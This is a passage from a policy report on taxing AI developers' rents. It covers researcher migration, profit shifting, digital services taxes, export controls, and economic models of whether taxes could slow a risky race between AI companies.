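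The moves came only after the tax changes, which makes it less likely that something else caused both. Corporate taxes affected moves by scientists who worked for companies but not by those at universities or in government. They also had no effect in states that tax a company based only on its sales there.

That last result matters for the design of a rent tax. Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion of rent, and 90 percent of its staff work in a state that taxes rent at 10 percent. If the state taxes a share of the rent equal to its share of the company's staff, the company owes $900 million and can save $100 million by moving a tenth of its staff elsewhere. Moving staff would save nothing if the state's share were based on the company's sales there instead. California already uses sales to determine its share of corporate profits.

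### What differs for AI researchers

Being close to others in the field helps keep AI researchers in California. The state had relatively high taxes throughout the period Moretti and Wilson studied, but still attracted scientists to Silicon Valley. Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors also respond less to a country's taxes when their employer does much of its research there. This may apply to researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Employees of multinationals respond more, probably because they can change countries without changing employers. For example, a Google researcher could ask to transfer from California to London.

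Restrictions on leaving or entering a country limit how much taxes affect migration. When the Soviet Union collapsed and its inventors could leave, the best of them tended to choose countries with lower top tax rates than other Russian inventors did. Tax rates had differed between countries before, but the inventors had been unable to act on the difference. Where more skilled people want American visas than the law allows, a tax that deters one applicant may open a place for another, and so change who comes more than the total number.

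Researchers paid in shares have a reason to stay if they would lose unvested shares by quitting, but once they can sell, they have a reason to move to a state without income tax. California can still tax people who leave on stock pay they earned by working there, so founders with large gains on shares they already own can save the most by moving. After accounting for income taxes, Akcigit and colleagues found that capital gains taxes had no significant effect on where inventors lived. But their main sample consisted of employees who did not own their patents, so this finding is weak evidence about founders.

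Americans can't escape a federal tax just by moving abroad, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. People who renounce their citizenship owe tax on their unrealized gains, currently at 23.8 percent, according to *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026). A founder with $10 billion of such gains would owe about $2.4 billion. A foreign researcher on a temporary visa can leave without paying this exit tax. A federal tax on high incomes would therefore probably drive away foreign researchers before American founders.

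### Who left California

The billionaire tax that Californians rejected would have applied to anyone living in the state on January 1, 2026. Fortune (2026) counted only six prominent billionaires who announced that they had left before then, including Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google and the investor Peter Thiel.

Page made the most complete break with California. Page's family office moved its registration to Delaware in late December, and he bought two Miami homes for $173.4 million, according to Lake's *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California* (2026). Lake's *Billionaire Uber cofounder Travis Kalanick moved to Texas* (2026) reports that Kalanick had owned a house in Texas for five years and made it his main residence two weeks before the deadline.

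Other departures are less certain. Brin bought a home on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe, but Boll and colleagues cite reports that he spends half his time in California and still works in Silicon Valley at Alphabet, Google's parent company. They think he would still have counted as a California resident. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta bought a Florida mansion in February, after the deadline. Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation suggests this might still have been early enough, because the residency rule was open to legal challenge.

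Some wealthy founders stayed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he was "perfectly fine" with the tax. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the defense company Anduril, opposed it but chose to stay, as Burleigh (2026) reports in *As Sergey Brin, Larry Page and the ultra-rich flee California*.

### What the departures would have cost

Six people are about 2.5 percent of the roughly 240 billionaires who lived in California at the start of 2026. But Page and Brin alone held almost a quarter of the group's wealth, so a few departures could remove much of the tax base. The main estimates differ on how much the tax base shrank and what California would have lost as a result.

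| | Boll and colleagues | Jaros and Rauh |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth that would have escaped the tax | 10%, through avoidance of every kind | 28.6%, through confirmed departures alone |
| Revenue from the tax | $104 billion | about $30 billion |
| Income tax that all the billionaires pay each year | about $3 billion | $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion |
| Overall effect on the state's finances | large gain | loss worth $38.9 billion today |

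Both sides took positions in the debate. Emmanuel Saez advised on the measure's design without pay, while Jaros and Rauh (2026), in *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, write from Stanford's Hoover Institution, which generally favors lower taxes. Jaros and Rauh almost certainly count Brin as having left in their 28.6 percent figure. They also reduce the expected revenue to allow for possible defeats in court. Boll and colleagues' estimate would fall to $89 billion if Page, Thiel, Kalanick and one other billionaire had left in time but Brin had not.

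Boll and colleagues have better evidence on the income tax lost when the richest billionaires leave. Using company filings, they estimate that Page and Brin together paid an average of about $128 million a year in income tax on their Alphabet wealth from 2019 to 2025. In three of those years neither paid any, because they sold no shares and received no dividends. An estimate that assumes income tax rises in proportion to wealth would therefore greatly overstate what California loses when they leave.

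The total loss depends even more on how long the departures last. In Boll and colleagues' scenario with more departures, California loses $0.51 billion of income tax a year, or about $2.6 billion over five years. A permanent loss would be about $34 billion in present value at a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the rate that Boll and colleagues say an earlier version of the Hoover estimate used.

Boll and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to leave permanently because of a one-time tax. But the measure would also have removed a 0.4 percent limit on taxes on assets such as shares. *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, an earlier essay on the Hoover estimate, argues that billionaires would therefore expect more taxes. It points out that California introduced a temporary income tax increase in 2012 and later extended it through 2030. Billionaires could reasonably suspect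 more taxes for that reason, but it doesn't show that they would stay away if no further wealth tax followed.

California's Legislative Analyst expected Proposition 40 to raise tens of billions of dollars and possibly reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year, according to *California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* (Croucher, 2026).

### Moving a home and moving a laboratory

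Google's researchers do not have to move to Nevada when Brin buys a house there. California start-ups received an average of 47.7 percent of American start-up investment from 2006 to 2024, and 81.6 percent in the first half of 2026, after the tax was proposed. Boll and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. Investment in these two companies could hide a decline among smaller ones, but nothing in the figures suggests that the proposed tax drove away investors in the leading developers.

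Croucher describes similar evidence from Scandinavia. In a study published in the *American Economic Review* in October 2026, each percentage point added to the top wealth tax rate reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent, but reduced investment by only 0.07 percent. Businesses mostly seem to have kept operating after their owners moved away.

The effect on new companies could be larger. A founder usually works in the same place as the first employees, so one who chooses Texas over California to avoid a future wealth tax also puts the laboratory in Texas. Counts of departing billionaires don't include such founders, because they were never rich California residents.

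A rent tax could also lead researchers to change employers without moving. If the tax lowers the value of one company's shares, a researcher paid partly in those shares may prefer to work for a company that doesn't owe the tax. The employer could offer more shares to make up the difference, at its other shareholders' expense.

### Tracing researchers after a tax change

Many AI researchers rarely patent anything, but their papers usually list their employers, and tax records show where they live. *Millionaire Migration in California*, for example, uses 25 years of tax returns from all the state's top earners. Linking such records to papers would show whether researchers who changed their address also changed where they worked.

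Economists could use Anthropic's public offering to study whether people move to avoid taxes. They could compare employees who had large gains on their shares with colleagues in similar jobs who joined later and had small gains. If more of the employees with large gains moved to states without income tax before selling, taxes would be the likely reason. If those who moved kept working for the same teams, California would have lost tax revenue but little research.

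The best test of moves between countries would be a new tax break like Denmark's, with an earnings threshold that some AI researchers pass and others narrowly miss. Economists should count the researchers who arrive from abroad separately from those who stay, and check whether the newcomers' former employers replace them. If the employers do, the tax break may have increased the total number of AI researchers as well as moving some of them.

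## Whether frontier AI development would move abroad

Frontier AI development, the work of building the most capable models, would leave the United States only if whole teams moved or companies hired their next teams abroad. A tax can also shift profits and computing capacity abroad, and people often mistake either shift for the loss of a laboratory. A developer could report its profits in Ireland and train its models in Abu Dhabi while all its researchers stayed in San Francisco.

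### How much would reappear elsewhere

**Leakage** is the share of the activity lost in a taxing country that reappears in other countries. Suppose American developers spend $100 billion a year on frontier research and a tax cuts this by $20 billion. If spending in other countries rises by $8 billion as a result, leakage is 8/20, or 40 percent, and the world spends $12 billion less. At 100 percent leakage, the tax would move research abroad without reducing the world total.

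Economists who study carbon taxes distinguish between companies that move their factories abroad and foreign rivals that expand because the taxed companies produce less. In the AI example, $5 billion of the $8 billion might be American developers' spending in London or Abu Dhabi, and the other $3 billion might be expansion by Chinese developers.

A developer moves its own work abroad to keep more of its rent, so that choice depends on average effective tax rates. An American tax helps foreign rivals only if it leads the American developer to raise its prices or do less research. A rent tax that met all of Brown's conditions would not cause either. A tax on computing would help rivals because it makes every model more expensive to build. A rent tax without refunds would also help them if it stopped risky projects.

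### Profits that leave as license fees

Profits are the easiest thing for an AI developer to move abroad. Suppose a developer's British subsidiary receives £100 million from customers and spends £20 million on local staff and computing. At Britain's 25 percent corporate tax rate, it would owe £20 million on its £80 million profit. If it also pays another company in the same group £75 million for the right to use the model, it reports £5 million of profit and owes £1.25 million.

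Such a fee can be legitimate, because somebody had to pay for training the model. Tax authorities allow a deduction only for the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on. That price is hard to establish because few unrelated companies buy the rights to a leading model. The group saves the most tax when a subsidiary in a low-tax country owns the model and receives the fee.

In the main scenario of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the license fees that escape British corporate tax equal about 13 percent of the country's output each year. A 10 percent levy on the value that AI produces in Britain raises 3.7 percent of output. It raises the same amount if the developer moves most of its servers abroad, because the levy depends on where people use the AI.

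The developer can still reduce the levy by booking its British income in another country. In the simulation that combines several taxes on AI, revenue falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output when booking income abroad becomes easier. Governments would therefore also need rules about where companies record their sales and fees.

These figures depend on the assumption that AI's owners take a quarter of the value produced by work that AI and office workers do together. The simulation also assumes that competition eventually eliminates other profits, which is partly why corporate tax raises so little. Today, though, Microsoft and other suppliers make large profits that governments can tax. If developers respond to the levy by offering less capable AI in Britain, output in the simulation ends up about a fifth lower, although its author, Leonard Wossnig, calls the size of that loss illustrative.

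American developers would find it harder to escape an American tax this way. The United States already taxes its companies' foreign profits, though at a lower rate than domestic ones, and a rent tax could cover their worldwide profits at the full rate. An American company that merges with a foreign one to change its legal home is generally still taxed as American if its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new group, unless the group does substantial business in the new country. A start-up could avoid these rules by incorporating abroad from the beginning.

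### Taxing where the customers are

A government can remove the tax reason for relocating by taxing rent according to where a company's customers live. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion of rent a year and makes 60 percent of its sales to Americans, while a foreign rival earns the same rent but makes 10 percent of its sales to Americans. The table shows what each would owe the United States under two versions of a 50 percent rent tax, assuming rent is proportional to sales.

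| Tax owed to the United States ($ billion) | Developer in California | Same developer after moving to Abu Dhabi | Foreign rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on rent where the laboratory is | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax on rent from American customers | 9 | 9 | 1.5 |

Under the tax based on where customers are, the developer gains nothing by moving, and the rival has no tax advantage in the American market. The United States collects less from the developer because it leaves the rent from foreign customers to other governments. But business customers can change their location on paper. For example, an American bank could buy its AI services through an Irish subsidiary.

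Governments have tried to agree on a limited version of this idea, known as Pillar One, which would make some of the largest multinationals pay part of their income tax where their customers are. More than 140 countries have negotiated over it in talks hosted by the OECD, but they have not reached an agreement (Tax Foundation, *Digital Services Taxes Europe*).

Many countries have introduced digital services taxes, which fall on large technology companies' revenue from a country's users, whether or not the companies have offices there. These taxes give a company no reason to move its laboratory, but like any tax on revenue, they aren't neutral. A 3 percent tax on all of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would have cost the company about $1 billion, even though it made an operating loss.

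Whether such a tax changes prices depends on what it costs to serve one more customer. If a company sells q units at a price p, each unit costs c to supply and the tax rate is t, it keeps

(1 − t)pq − cq = (1 − t)[pq − cq/(1 − t)]

The company therefore sets its price as if each unit cost c/(1 − t). EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* uses Facebook as an example. If showing another advertisement costs Facebook nothing, then c is zero, and the tax takes part of its revenue without changing its most profitable price. An AI company, however, pays for computing every time someone uses its model. If an answer costs 60 cents to produce, the company sets its price as if the answer cost 61.2 cents under a 2 percent tax, or 66.7 cents under a 10 percent tax.

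EconoFact considers it unresolved whether companies or their customers bear the tax, even for existing digital services. Some companies raised prices to pass on part of the cost, according to the British government's *Digital Services Tax review report*.

### The American response

Britain's digital services tax takes 2 percent of revenue from social media, search engines and online marketplaces. It raised £944 million in the 2025–26 tax year, 17 percent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). Subscriptions to an AI coding assistant fall outside all three categories. A chatbot that searches the web is harder to classify, because British law doesn't define "search engine". The tax authority's guidance, *DST16200*, uses the ordinary meaning, a service whose core purpose is to let people search for webpages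 or information across the internet.

In a September 2026 letter, campaign groups urged the British government to keep its digital services tax despite American lobbying and to extend it to AI companies (Tax Justice UK, *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax*, 2026). Other European countries' digital services taxes mostly cover advertising, online platforms and streaming, so, like Britain's, they would miss most of what AI developers sell.

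The main obstacle to extending digital services taxes is the United States. On June 26, 2026, President Trump threatened an immediate 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes one, even if it has a trade deal with the United States (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). Britain sells Americans more than £50 billion of goods a year, so such a tariff would cost it far more than its digital services tax raises.

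Trump might not be able to impose the threatened tariff immediately. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that in February the Supreme Court struck down tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. He replaced them with a 10 percent tariff under a law that limits such tariffs to 150 days. Another law allows longer-lasting tariffs after an investigation into unfair trade. The United States used it against several digital taxes between 2019 and 2021, then suspended the tariffs. Herzfeld (2026), in *Mocking Up the Digital Services Tax War Games*, asks how realistic the new threat is, given that these taxes apply to few companies at low rates.

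American pressure has still had some effect. Canada repealed its digital services tax and India dropped a similar one. But the European Union refused to give way, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*. Poland was still preparing a new tax in late July, according to EY (2026).

### The minimum tax and its exception for American companies

The global minimum tax limits how much companies can save by moving profits on paper. If a large multinational pays less than 15 percent in a country, that country can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If that country doesn't, the original rules let the parent company's country collect the difference or, failing that, other countries where the multinational operates.

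In January 2026, the countries participating in the global minimum tax exempted groups with American parent companies from everything except the domestic top-up taxes. The United States argued that its own taxes on foreign profits were strong enough. A&O Shearman's *The side by side package and the global minimum tax* describes the United States as the only country whose companies qualify so far.

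If an American developer reports $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, that country can still collect another $1 billion. If it doesn't, other participating countries can no longer collect that money, and the only additional tax is the American tax on foreign profits. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, call the arrangement flawed but prefer it to abandoning the minimum tax.

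A 15 percent global minimum tax would do little to stop developers from moving abroad to avoid a 50 percent rent tax. A developer that moved its headquarters to Britain would lose the American exemption from the minimum tax, but that loss would be small compared with the rent tax it avoided. The 2026 agreement also treats tax incentives more favorably when they depend on real activity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*. Governments therefore have more room to compete for laboratories and data centers than for profits shifted on paper.

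### What ties developers to the United States

Export controls on chips give AI developers a strong reason to stay in the United States or move only to its allies. American law covers advanced AI chips even when they are made in Taiwan. A developer that moved to the Gulf to avoid an American tax would still need the US government's permission to buy them, and could be refused. A developer that moved to Britain or Japan would have much less trouble buying them.

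Security rules also make it harder for developers to leave the United States. Classified contracts generally require approved buildings and staff with security clearance, and the federal government can block foreign purchases of American companies for security reasons. These rules matter most to developers that want defense contracts, and they wouldn't stop an American company from opening a laboratory in an allied country.

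Access to capital is a weaker reason for AI companies to stay in the United States, even though American investors have supplied much of their money. Foreign companies can sell shares on American stock exchanges, and investors from Japan and Abu Dhabi already own part of OpenAI. The need for electricity may push companies to build data centers abroad, since American sites can wait years for a connection. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Researchers in San Francisco can train models there, so the data center could grow without the laboratory moving abroad.

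Experienced teams are harder to replace than servers, and many researchers want to work near others in the field. But a company can build up a foreign laboratory without asking anyone to move. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Google could respond to an American tax by hiring there instead of in California. Other developers could do the same more slowly. Developers are therefore more likely to shift hiring gradually to allied countries, and put some computing capacity in the Gulf for its electricity, than to move to the Gulf suddenly.

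### Chinese rivals and the risk of less careful development

A tax could shift customers to Chinese developers even if no American developer moved abroad. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Wossnig cites a venture capitalist's estimate that about four in five start-ups building on open-weight models use a Chinese one. An American developer that raised its prices to cover a tax on computing could lose customers to these models, even if those customers ran them in American data centers.

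Some opponents of slowing American developers argue that leakage could make AI more dangerous if the work goes to developers that take less care. In the example, American spending falls by $20 billion, American developers spend $5 billion more abroad and Chinese rivals spend $3 billion more. Suppose that each dollar of American spending carries one unit of risk wherever it takes place, and each dollar of the rivals' spending carries k units. Total risk then changes, in billions of units, by

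−20 + 5 + 3k

The tax increases risk if k is above 5. If the whole $8 billion came from rivals, the threshold would be 2.5. Nobody can measure risk per dollar this precisely, but the example shows why it matters who does the extra spending. An American team that moves to London probably takes its safety practices with it, although it comes under a different government's rules.

The usual reply is that Chinese developers can't replace lost American development because they lack chips, not customers or ambition. An American tax wouldn't give them more chips unless export controls failed or Chinese factories caught up. This argument is persuasive for training new frontier models, which takes enormous computing power, but weaker for models that already exist, because customers can supply the computers to run them.

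Even if no AI development moved abroad, the American lead could shrink. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a tax slows them by 10 percent. After two years they would have made only about 21.6 months' worth of progress, so the lead would fall to about 3.6 months if their rivals did not slow down. The rivals might slow down too, since they learn from American models. Whether a smaller lead would make developers less careful is a separate question about how they behave in a race.

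### No estimate yet

Nobody has published an estimate of leakage for frontier AI. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water could lead AI companies to look for the lowest-tax jurisdiction, including abroad. The closest evidence comes from American states. Wilson found that nearly all the research attracted by state tax credits came from other states, which implies leakage close to 100 percent. Leakage between countries should be lower, because export controls, visas and distance make moving harder. It would probably fall further if several countries taxed AI together, as Devereux and Griffith's European evidence suggests.

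To measure relocation, economists would need to know how many researchers each developer employs in each country and how much it spends there on training models. A government could require large developers to start reporting this before it introduced a tax. If Google's research staff grew faster in London and more slowly in California after the tax, while companies not subject to it showed no such shift, the tax would be the likely cause. Economists could use each company's total spending to tell whether it had moved research or cut it.

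Expansion by rivals needs a different test, based on an event that slows American developers for reasons unrelated to China, such as a long delay in connecting new data centers to the grid. If Chinese developers then trained more or larger models than they had planned, they had spare capacity to offset the American slowdown. If they gained customers but trained no more than planned, a chip shortage would probably explain it, and an American tax would probably cause little leakage in frontier research until that shortage eased.

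## Whether taxing AI profits would slow a dangerous race

This report has so far treated slower AI development as a drawback of taxing rents. Some people would consider it a benefit, because they fear that companies racing to build more powerful AI will neglect safety and cause a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. If companies race for profit, a tax that shrinks the winner's profit might slow them down and give safety researchers more time.

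### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every precaution slows a team down. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between zero and one. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is zero, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is one.

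If all teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, where e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so there is a 60 percent chance of disaster. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.2, half of the leader's 0.4 chance of success, so the second team stays behind. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the second team could win with a safety of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by losing. The leader therefore keeps its safety at 0.4.

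The race becomes more dangerous when more teams compete and when they know each other's capabilities. If enmity is one and capabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, two teams face a 50 percent risk of disaster when they know neither their own capability nor the other's, and a 67 percent risk when they know both. With five teams, the risks are 80 and 83 percent.

### Giving up the winnings

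A tax could reduce the risk in this model by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to donate a large part of any extremely large profits, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race model and found that it could also make the winner more careful.

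Suppose the winner gives up a share τ of its profits, and d measures how much the companies dislike what the money buys. If d is zero, they value it as much as keeping the profits. If d is one, it is worth nothing to them. The winner's safety is then

Δ/(λe), where λ = (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

In the example, giving up half of the profits raises safety from 0.4 to 0.72 if d is 0.2. If d is 1, λ is also 1 and safety stays at 0.4.

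When companies give up half of the profits but value what the money buys, they benefit from that half whoever wins, so they have less reason to take risks to win. If they don't value it, giving up half of the profits halves the value of both winning and losing, and they race exactly as before. A tax would therefore make this race safer only if AI companies cared about what the government bought with the revenue.

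That conclusion depends on the questionable assumption that a loser values a rival's success in proportion to the profits the rival keeps. A losing company might benefit in other ways, for example by using the winner's AI in its own business. A tax on the winner would not reduce that benefit, so it would narrow the gap between winning and losing even if the government wasted the money.

Bova and colleagues studied a voluntary pledge that takes effect only if every company signs. In the example with d at 0.2, the leader would sign a pledge to give up half of its profits, because doing so raises its expected value from the race from 0.4 to 0.65. Giving up 65 percent would bring full safety and raise that value to 0.87. Once everyone's capability is known, the leader would refuse every pledge if d were above about 0.71. By the same equations, a compulsory tax of 88 percent would still bring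 full safety at a d of 0.8, although the leader would be worse off than without the tax.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company that wins such a race might become powerful enough to ignore its pledge. The winner might also be able to resist a tax, and companies that expected this would race as if there were no tax.

In 2019, OpenAI set a similar limit, capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promising anything above that to its nonprofit parent. It removed its profit caps when it restructured in 2025. The original cap didn't stop OpenAI from developing AI quickly, but it still allowed investors very large returns and didn't apply to OpenAI's rivals.

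### A commercial prize and a shared risk

In Gan's model, three AI developers choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A developer that spends more finishes sooner and has a better chance p of winning a commercial prize worth Π. But faster development leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, and a catastrophe at one developer destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each developer also has a value B, whether or not it wins. Its payoff is the chance that they all survive, discounted for the time it takes to finish, multiplied by

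Πp + B

Gan starts with a prize of 3B, which is half of the three developers' total value of 6B. With N developers, each will accept another month's delay only if that reduces the accumulated hazard, a measure of the risk of catastrophe, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly interest rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of total value. Gan uses an r of 0.25 percent, a κ of 7.5 percent and a π of one half, so a developer demands a reduction of about 8.3 percent for each month of delay, almost all of it because of the prize.

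If the prize falls from half of total value to a quarter, the developers cut capability research from 50 to 8 percent of their computing, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Gan doesn't model a tax, but the equations imply that a tax would have this effect if it took two thirds of the prize and none of the developers' other value. The prize initially equals that other value, so taking two thirds of it would leave it at a quarter of the remaining total.

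A tax that took the same share of everything would not affect the race, because it would multiply both Π and B by 1 − t and leave the prize's share at one half. Each developer would gain less by winning but also lose less in a catastrophe. This is Brown's result, with the danger of losing the company in place of the cost of investing.

The table compares these taxes with direct limits on research. The rows for taxes are inferences from Gan's equations.

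| Policy | Computing spent on capability research | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Equal tax on all company value | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two-thirds tax on the prize alone | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| 100% tax on the prize alone | 0.3% | 55 | 12% |
| Common limit that adds at most 12 months | 8% | 30 | 47% |
| Common limit that is best for the developers together | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

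These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The 75 percent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the developers would spend half of their computing on research. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, taxing away the whole prize would reduce it to about 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were below about 12 percent, developers would spend more than half of their computing on research even with no prize to win, because they are impatient and ignore the danger they pose to one another. Surveys of AI researchers, which ask a somewhat different question, report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

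No actual tax would fall on the prize alone. A rent tax comes closer than an ordinary corporate tax, but it would also fall on any rent the losers earned. A windfall tax that starts only at enormous profits comes closest. Boadway and Keen showed that such a tax also discourages risky projects, so a government that used it to slow the race would also deter some projects unrelated to the race. Refunds for losses would protect those projects, but deducting research costs could also keep the race going, as it does in Tullock's contest. Gan's model can't show how far, because it leaves out what developers spend on research.

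The model also assumes that developers care about a catastrophe only because it would destroy their companies. Suppose instead that a company's leaders could add $10 billion to its expected profit by going faster, but consider the extra risk to human life as bad as losing $6 billion. Without a tax, they would go faster. A 50 percent tax on all profit would cut the gain to $5 billion, so they would hold back. Even an equal tax on all company value would therefore slow developers who care about the lives a catastrophe would take.

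### The number of rivals and the money they have

A company that raises less money because of a tax might cut safety spending before it slows its research. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings the most capable AI sooner. It can also lower the risk of catastrophe when there are few companies, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but it raises the risk when the number of companies exceeds a critical level.

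Above that number, companies keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. In a summary published by the researchers' university (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win. She adds that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources" and suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. By this reasoning, a tax that left a few leading developers short of money could slow them down and still make a catastrophe more likely.

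A tax on computing raises a similar problem. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager found in 2023 that more expensive computing makes similar companies safer only if extra spending improves their AI's performance faster than it improves safety; otherwise, the companies spend less on safety.

The government could spend the revenue on safety research. That would replace some of the lost money, and AI companies would probably value it more than most public spending, as Bova and colleagues' model requires. But most of the revenue might arrive only after the most dangerous part of the race. To fund the research in time, the government would then have to borrow against future revenue, as Senator Kelly's bill would do for worker programs.

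Better safety research would also lead companies to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept the same research share. Because they speed up in response, the risk falls only to 66 percent.

The government could also pay the revenue to the losers. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries deciding when to deploy AI that surpasses human abilities. If deployment costs I, the AI is safe with probability q, and the loser receives a share S of its value, a country deploys as soon as the AI is worth

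I / [q(1 − 2S)]

If the cost is $100 billion and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, a country deploys it once it is worth $125 billion. If the loser of the race receives a quarter of the value, the country waits until the AI is worth $250 billion, which leaves more time for safety research. If the two countries share the value equally, neither has a reason to deploy first.

Tan's model has a fixed number of players. In a real industry, payments to losers would attract companies with little chance of winning, and in most of these models extra rivals make a race more dangerous. A government could pay only companies already competing, but that would reward them for being early and leave newcomers at a disadvantage.

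### How people behave when they fall behind

Most of these models assume that players calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

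The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points. But the more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to lose everything. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that players' attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players responded mainly to their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. If both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result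 was not significant in every version of the analysis.

The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. They fit the idea that people take risks to avoid being left behind. A tax would reduce this risk-taking only if it made finishing second less bad relative to finishing first. The experiment did not test this because it never varied the prize.

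The rules of the game suggest that even a large tax might do little to discourage unsafe choices. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who also chose Safe for nine rounds would expect 59 points. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, choosing Unsafe once would raise that to about 103 points. If a tax cut the prize from 100 points to 50, one Unsafe choice would still raise the expected total from 34 to 56.

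### Power, mission and rival states

People may want to build the most capable AI first for reasons other than profit. Suppose half of Gan's prize is power or fame that a government can't tax. A two-thirds tax on the other half cuts the prize from 3B to 2B, and the hazard reduction developers would need to accept a month's delay falls from 8.3 percent to about 6.8 percent. If the whole prize were money, the same tax would lower the required reduction to 4.5 percent.

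A sense of mission can make a tax even less effective. Suppose that in Tan's model a country thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If it values avoiding a catastrophe at $1 trillion, deploying first is worth an extra $100 billion to it. That is enough to cover the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the AI had no commercial value. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium and attributes similar reasoning to the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei.

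Concern about catastrophe can therefore strengthen or weaken the effect of a tax, depending on how safe a company thinks its rivals are. Leaders who expect rivals to be just as careful have a reason to slow down once a tax reduces their profits, but those who think only they can build AI safely have a reason to hurry, whatever the tax.

Tan's players are countries, which want military and political power and don't pay corporate tax. If the United States and China are the real rivals, an American tax on profits would not change what either government hopes to win. If the tax slowed American developers, it could help developers in China. The American government might also subsidize American developers to make up for the tax.

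The case for a tax is weaker if AI is not a winner-take-all market. Customers can switch to a better model when one comes out, so a few months' lead may not be worth much. If a head start were half as valuable in Gan's model, the developers would spend only 8 percent of their computing on capability research even without a tax, and the risk would be 49 percent. The two-thirds tax on the prize would then lower the risk to about 33 percent, a smaller fall than in the original example.

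### Limiting speed directly

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down until safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026). Critics warned that government limits might mainly protect the leading companies and their rents.

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two companies interested only in profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading company's AI has advanced beyond what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a company that is ahead will pause because a disaster would end its own profits. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending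 on what each company expects the other to do.

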